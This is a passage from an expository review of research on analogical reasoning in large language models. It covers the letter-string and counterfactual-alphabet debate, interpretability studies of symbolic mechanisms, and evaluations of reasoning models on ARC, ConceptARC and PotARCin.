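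Lewis and Mitchell wrote the paraphrases because the correct story often resembled the source story sentence by sentence, which could have been a shortcut to the answer. Removing the resemblance lowered GPT-4's score by 14 points and people's by 8. With only 18 stories, they could not tell whether GPT-4 was really more sensitive to wording than people were.

### The counting objection

In April 2024, Webb, Holyoak and Lu had replied to the first two critiques with *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that memorisation could not explain their original results, because they had invented the digit matrices and several of the letter-string variants. In one variant, the solver is told that pqr changes to pqs and must work out what "cold, cool, warm" changes to.

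They attributed the failures on reordered alphabets to poor counting, because the solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet and language models are known to count badly. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It usually wrote a short program to look up the positions, without being told to. In the reordered example above, the change from bfzt to bfzn becomes 6-7-8-9 to 6-7-8-10. The letters pdic are 21-22-23-24, so the answer is 21-22-23-25, or pdis.

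When it could run code, GPT-4 performed about as well as 196 people on problems with steps of one or two letters. It did equally well on a newly shuffled alphabet, so it had probably not memorised the problems that Hodel and West had published. It got 50 of 120 problems wrong, including all 20 that required correcting a letter out of sequence, although 16 of those 20 answers followed another valid rule. One group of errors supports the counting explanation particularly well. On ten problems, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a letter two places further on. It failed nine because it assumed a step of one instead of running code to measure the step. On the tenth, it measured the step and answered correctly.

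A weakness of the comparison was that GPT-4 with code also wrote out its reasoning, whereas plain GPT-4 had to give only an answer. The version published in *PNAS Nexus*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), reports controls for this. Plain GPT-4 scored 21.7 percent, and the code-running version scored 22.5 percent when told not to use code. Plain GPT-4 did better when asked to reason step by step, but still scored well below people. The improvement therefore came mostly from the ability to run code.

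### How much counting explains

Lewis and Mitchell denied that the problems require counting. A solver can see that s comes after c without knowing, for example, that p is the 21st letter. The solver needs only the idea of a successor and the order printed in the prompt, and GPT-4 named the next letter almost perfectly in the comprehension checks. This is a good answer for problems with a step of one, but a weaker one for the larger steps that Hodel and West used.

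The checks, however, test only the second of the solver's two tasks. A solver must first recognise that t and n are neighbours in the example, and then find the neighbour of c. Webb and colleagues tested something close to the first task by asking GPT-4 for the interval between two letters, which ranged from two places back to two places forward. GPT-4 answered correctly only 10.8 percent of the time. Random guesses among those values would do at least as well, so the wording of the question may have added to the difficulty. The two groups also used different versions of GPT-4, and most of Lewis and Mitchell's alphabets were less thoroughly shuffled.

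If GPT-4 does fail at recognising which letters are neighbours, Webb and colleagues would call this a counting problem that gets in the way of the analogy, whereas Lewis and Mitchell consider recognising a "successor" in an unfamiliar order part of the abstraction they set out to test. Lewis and Mitchell also objected that turning letters into numbers defeats the purpose of letter-string problems, from which Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately excluded arithmetic.

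Webb and colleagues accepted that the code turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, but argued that people do this too. Cognitive scientists call this re-representation, which means changing how one describes a situation so that it matches another better. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, list it among the basic processes of analogy. The code results show that GPT-4 could choose a useful description and often infer the rule from it, which is hard to explain as recall of stored answers. They don't show how well it grasps "successor" without the translation into numbers.

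Counting also cannot explain the other results in the fuller study. The digits in a matrix are the same wherever the blank is, and choosing between two stories requires no counting. Webb and colleagues did not discuss these results in either version of their reply. They did argue more broadly that a test should avoid incidental demands that hide the ability it is meant to measure, and that argument could apply here.

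The moved blank may be such a demand. GPT models learn by predicting the next item in a text, which is also what the task requires when the blank is in the last cell. When the blank is elsewhere, the model has to use cells on both sides of it and write the answer out of sequence. GPT-4 located the blank correctly in all nine checks, but locating a gap is easier than filling it. The prompt also told the model to give only the answer, which left no room to work through the grid first. Lewis and Mitchell did not test whether GPT-4 would recover if it could first rearrange the rows so that the blank came last.

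Even if this explanation is right, it weakens the original claim. If a blank in the middle makes the task harder for reasons unrelated to analogy, then the 81 percent score partly reflects the easier position of the blank at the end. The order effect in the stories is harder to dismiss, since the comparison and the format are the same in both orders. It suggests a bias towards the first answer, as well as some real ability to pick the right story.

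### Evidence from inside the models

Webb and colleagues wrote that settling the question would require studying the models' internal workings. Webb then took part in such a study, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). It examined Llama3-70B, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. The team gave the model patterns of random words in the form ABA or ABB. For instance, after "cup road cup" and "tree ink tree", it should complete "sand bell" with "sand". The model was right 95 percent of the time.

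Yang and colleagues traced the answer through three groups of attention heads, components that pass information from one position in a text to another:

1. Early heads label a word as A or B according to which other word it matches.
2. Middle heads predict whether A or B comes next.
3. Late heads find the word that has that role in the current example.

To test this account, they copied the activity of these heads from a prompt with one rule into a prompt with the other, and the model's output shifted towards the first rule's answer. When they disabled the most important heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had no comparable effect until almost all were off.

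This is good evidence that a language model can do more than retrieve similar text. But the labels were not perfectly abstract, because the early and middle heads kept some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggested that this might explain why models reason better about some subjects than others. It could also help explain why models struggle with unfamiliar alphabets, but the task involved only sameness, not alphabetical order.

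Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied problems closer to the disputed ones. She found the same three stages in a small model, Gemma 2-2B, as it solved letter-string problems in the normal alphabet. The leading heads in the second and third stages were the same as for ABA and ABB patterns, but those in the first stage were different. With ten solved examples, the model got 99.8 percent of successor problems and 76.4 percent of predecessor problems right. Wessel did not test reordered alphabets.

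Li and Webb (2026) report in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that whether a model develops such a mechanism depends heavily on its training data. They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, then altered the internal signal for a word's role and measured how often the answer switched to the one the opposite rule would give. Networks trained on 100 words and two rules solved new problems correctly, but their answers switched only 5 percent of the time. With ten rules in training, answers switched 95 percent of the time. Much longer training also produced the mechanism in networks that had at first solved the problems another way.

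Li and Webb also trained networks on words that always had the same role, either A or B. These networks scored near the maximum on ordinary test problems. When the words swapped roles, the networks trained on only 100 words failed because they had learned which word went where instead of the rule. Networks trained on larger vocabularies still succeeded. Correct answers on familiar problems can therefore come from either a rule or a shortcut, and changing the task can help distinguish them. None of these studies examined the internal workings of GPT-3 or GPT-4, so it remains unknown whether those models used a rule or a shortcut to solve the letter-string problems.

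It is also unclear how newer models would do. Lewis and Mitchell used simple prompts and tested no reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out many intermediate steps before answering. Searches of preprints found no test of a 2025 or 2026 reasoning model on letter strings with reordered alphabets.

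## Reasoning models: right answers and the rules behind them

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC contests, tested a preview version on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, had reached about 5 percent on ARC. The preview of o3 made several separate attempts at each puzzle, and the most frequent answer counted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

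| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough". In his view, earlier language models stored many small procedures and fetched whichever one suited the prompt, so they failed when a puzzle needed a new combination. He speculated that o3 builds a new procedure, expressed in words, by searching through possible chains of steps. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubted that o3 does any such search, and OpenAI has not revealed how the model works.

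Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, found the performance of OpenAI's model "quite amazing", but thought it went against two assumptions that had drawn her to ARC: that a solver would need hardly any training on such puzzles, and that it would use little computation. OpenAI had trained the model on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. Mitchell at first described the model's method as "brute force", but took the term back because the model generates its attempts in an intelligent way.

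Mitchell was most curious about whether o3 solved the puzzles with the kind of abstraction Chollet wanted to measure. She recalled a neural network that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well but did far worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned specific arrangements of pixels rather than the concepts of a paddle and a ball. She suggested testing o3 on variations of its puzzles and looking at how well such systems explain their own answers.

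### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

In the study by Beger and colleagues, her group followed the second suggestion. The study first appeared in October 2025, and they have since revised and retitled it. The new title contrasts performance, the score on a test, with competence, the ability the test is meant to measure.

The study used the 480 test grids of ConceptARC. The main models were OpenAI's o3 (the released version, which differs from the preview) and its smaller o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had one attempt and had to give both the answer grid and the rule behind it. It received the grids either as rows of digits or as images, and in some runs it could write and run Python code.

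| Solver | Digits | Digits, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 76% | 6% | 29% |
| o4-mini | 71% | 78% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 60% | 4% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 55% | 5% | 7% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| People | | | 73% | |

Given the grids as digits, o3 did slightly better than people. Some of the other scores depend on how strictly answers are marked. Claude's score rises from 60 to 72.5 percent if correct grids in the wrong notation also count.

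Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand into three kinds. An intended rule fits the demonstrations and uses the abstraction the puzzle's designer had in mind. An unintended rule also fits the demonstrations but uses a different pattern. An incorrect rule does not fit them, although the answer grid may still be right.

One of Claude's answers illustrates an unintended rule. The puzzle shows a stack of overlapping shapes, and the solver must find the one at the bottom. Claude picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. A shape that others partly cover has cells missing, so its density tends to be low. The rule worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on all of the puzzle's test grids. It would fail on a similar puzzle in which the bottom shape was denser than the ones above it. For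 this concept, "top and bottom" in three dimensions, 71 percent of the rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended when the models worked from digits.

The next table covers right answers only. The models worked from digits and could use Python.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
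| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

About 27 percent of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. If only right answers with an intended rule counted, o3's score would fall from 76 to 55 percent. People's score would fall from 73 percent to about two-thirds, assuming their unclear rules matched the intended ones as often as their clear rules did.

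### How much the rules reveal

The last column of the table greatly affects the comparison. Leaving out the unclear human rules raises people's share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7 to 9 percent. If every unclear rule was unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, but only a new study of people could rule it out. The 2023 experiment also collected no rules from people whose grids were wrong.

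Sorting the rules also involved judgement. Four team members independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 85 percent of the time on average. That agreement is high enough to trust a difference of 20 points, but not one of two or three.

A model might also find the answer in one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each answer grid matched the stated rule, and with digits it did in 92 to 98 percent of cases. This makes invented explanations less likely, but a model could still work out the grid first and then find a rule to fit it.

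The models also don't have a fixed way of solving each puzzle. When the team ran o3, Claude and Gemini three times on 48 grids, the overall percentages hardly changed, but the three runs produced the same kind of rule for a given grid only a little over half the time. A model that misses the intended idea in one run may well state it in the next.

A more basic objection is that an unintended rule need not be a mistake, since a few demonstrations always allow more than one rule and the prompt did not ask for the one a person would choose. Beger and colleagues accept that unhumanlike reasoning is sometimes useful, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences. But they argue that systems need to grasp human abstractions to generalise as people expect and explain themselves to people. The density rule illustrates their point, because someone who saw only the right answer would wrongly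 expect Claude to handle the next stack of shapes.

The comparison is also uneven because people saw pictures and the models saw digits. Some of o3's rules relied on the digits' values, such as selecting "the largest non-zero colour", which means nothing to someone looking at a picture. People's rules used words like "object" and "shape" more often, while the models' rules used more words like "cell", "row" and "value", which may partly reflect the format each was given. People might take similar shortcuts if they worked from digits, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that others had taken high scores on digits as proof of humanlike abstraction, and that they are disputing this inference. Their evidence is strong enough to dispute it, but does not show that the models lack the abstractions, since nearly three-quarters of o3's right answers came with the intended rule.

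In a preliminary experiment, they tested the reliance on digits more directly by replacing each digit with a symbol such as ! or @. They gave the digit and symbol versions of the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, at medium reasoning effort. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, and the model did each set twice.

| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77% and 81% | 63% and 67% |
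| ARC-AGI-2 | 23% and 23% | 17% and 13% |

Beger and colleagues concluded from the lower scores with symbols that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a notation it had probably never seen used for them. The ARC-AGI-2 figures come from one model at medium effort, so they do not indicate the best scores on that test.

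### Images instead of digits

With images, by contrast, the models' scores understated how often they found the intended rule. The models often stated it correctly but then failed to produce the grid that follows from it.

| Model (images, with Python) | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7% | 14% |

Many of the failures came from misreading the picture. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size or an object slightly out of place, in 49 percent of o3's answers and 77 percent of Gemini's. Python probably helped o3 by giving it access to image-processing software.

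Gemini's 6 percent, taken alone, understates its grasp of the concepts. But o3 also found fewer of the intended rules with images than with digits, so trouble reading the images does not explain all of the errors. With digits, it stated the intended rule for about 57 percent of the test grids, counting both right and wrong answers.

### Five uses of one rule

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more than apply it to one new grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) turned this idea into a test in *PotARCin*. The name combines ARC with "Potemkin understanding", a term from a 2025 paper by Mancoridis and colleagues, who looked for models that contradict themselves when answering related questions about one concept.

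After seeing the usual demonstrations, the model has to use the rule (for example, "move the shape one cell to the right") in five ways.

| Use | What the model does | Range of scores across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Writes a program that moves any such shape one cell to the right | 57–79% |
| Classification | Decides which of five pairs of grids follow the rule | 42–84% |
| Constrained generation | Makes up a new pair of grids that follows the rule | 65–88% |
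| Editing | Repairs a pair that contains an error | 69–88% |
| Inversion | Sees a final grid and finds a starting grid that leads to it | 77–91% |

These scores are for the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The next table compares the ordinary ARC score with the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five uses. The last column gives the share expected if the results on the five uses were independent.

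| Model | Ordinary ARC answer | All five uses | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 34% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 20% |

Scores drop by 25 to 52 points from the first column to the second, and the ranking also changes. Claude leads Kimi by 24 points on ordinary answers, but the two are about level on all five uses.

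Much of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each use 85 percent of the time, independently, will pass all five only 44 percent of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell acknowledge this and tested whether varying the use exposes failures that repetition would not. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. Trying each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure in 25.5 percent of trials, compared with 20.2 percent for trying a single use five times. Without constrained generation, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 percent. So the test seems to detect mostly general unreliability, and switching between uses adds little.

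They also report that models "frequently contradict" a rule they have stated correctly. When a model's program solved a puzzle's demonstrations and test grids, they compared it with the model's other answers. The program agreed with 99 percent of the right answers and 21 percent of the wrong ones. A wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a right program, so the second figure is close to what one would expect from the definitions. A more informative measure is how often a model with a right program went wrong elsewhere, which works out from the paper's counts at 7 percent of classification decisions, 16 percent of generated pairs and 10 percent of inversions. These are real lapses, since a person who could write the program would be expected to recognise most violations of it. But the models usually stayed consistent, even though each use of the rule came in a separate prompt that did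 not include their program.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell ran the models at low reasoning effort, so the scores are not the best these models can do. Turning off Claude's extended reasoning cut its score on all five uses from 38 to 22 percent, which suggests that more reasoning might raise it. The researchers also did not test people. In tests by LeGris, Vong and colleagues, people often got even the ordinary answer to these puzzles wrong on the first attempt, so many would presumably fail at least one of the five uses.

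The models scored lowest on P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand. They got 17 to 64 percent of ordinary answers right and passed all five uses on only 1 to 8 percent of puzzles. The team kept a puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it, which shows that the puzzles are solvable but not how well an ordinary person would do.

### Evidence from inside the models

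*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tests models for consistency and examines their internal activity. Mitchell is not one of its authors, although three of her collaborators are. The researchers wrote a program that generates ARC-style puzzles, used it to make 100 for each of the 16 ConceptARC concepts, and reviewed all 1,600 by hand. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids.

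They tested only open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. The puzzles are unlikely to be the problem, because in 69 percent of them every test grid was solved by at least one model.

Mondorf and colleagues studied how Qwen3.5-27B represents a puzzle by recording its internal activity just after it had processed the third demonstration. They compared this activity with that for two other puzzles, one with the same label and one with a different label, and measured how often the same-label puzzle was closer, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. For labels that name the operation, such as recolouring or removing an object, the rate peaked at 73 percent in the middle layers. For ConceptARC concepts, such as "inside and outside", it was 64.5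 percent at the same layer. Comparing only puzzles that look alike lowered the rate for operations by less than two points, so visual resemblance explains little of the grouping by operation.

The model therefore picks up something general that puzzles with different rules and layouts share, and this corresponds more closely to what happens to the objects than to the concept the puzzle is about. Mondorf and colleagues note that this is only a correlation, because they did not alter the model's internal activity to see whether its answers changed. A much smaller network they trained from scratch also gives reason for caution, because it grouped puzzles by operation even more clearly, at 86 percent, yet solved all ten test grids for only 2 percent of them. When they trained it on 24 examples of each puzzle instead of three, the share it solved rose to 58 percent. A network can evidently sort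 puzzles by operation well before it can carry out the operations reliably.

### Mitchell's position in 2026

Mitchell is still doubtful about language models, but her claims are more limited than in 2021. In a March interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she argued that dealing with novelty requires a "world model", or several of them, and that analogy is very much part of this. She did not think large language models "yet have that kind of capacity". She also said that people are less general than they suppose, and that their generality comes more from living among others than from individual intelligence. That September, she and her co-authors wrote in *PotARCin* that ARC-AGI-1 should not count as fully "solved" if the aim is a skill that a solver can use flexibly.

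*Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 episode of a Quanta Magazine podcast, presents Mitchell's view that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means. She recommends studying it with methods that psychologists have developed for babies and animals. One of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious movements by the people questioning him.

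The strongest contrary evidence comes from mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in one shot. Because nobody had solved the problem before, the model could not have remembered the solution. A proof is also harder to get right for the wrong reasons than a coloured grid, because the reasoning is part of the answer and mathematicians can check each step. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models cannot deal with novelty, but it leaves open whether they apply simple everyday concepts as consistently as people do, which is what Mitchell's group tests.

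These studies by her group also didn't test the leading models of late 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Beger and colleagues sorted rules only from models released in 2025, and PotARCin covers models from early 2026 at low effort.
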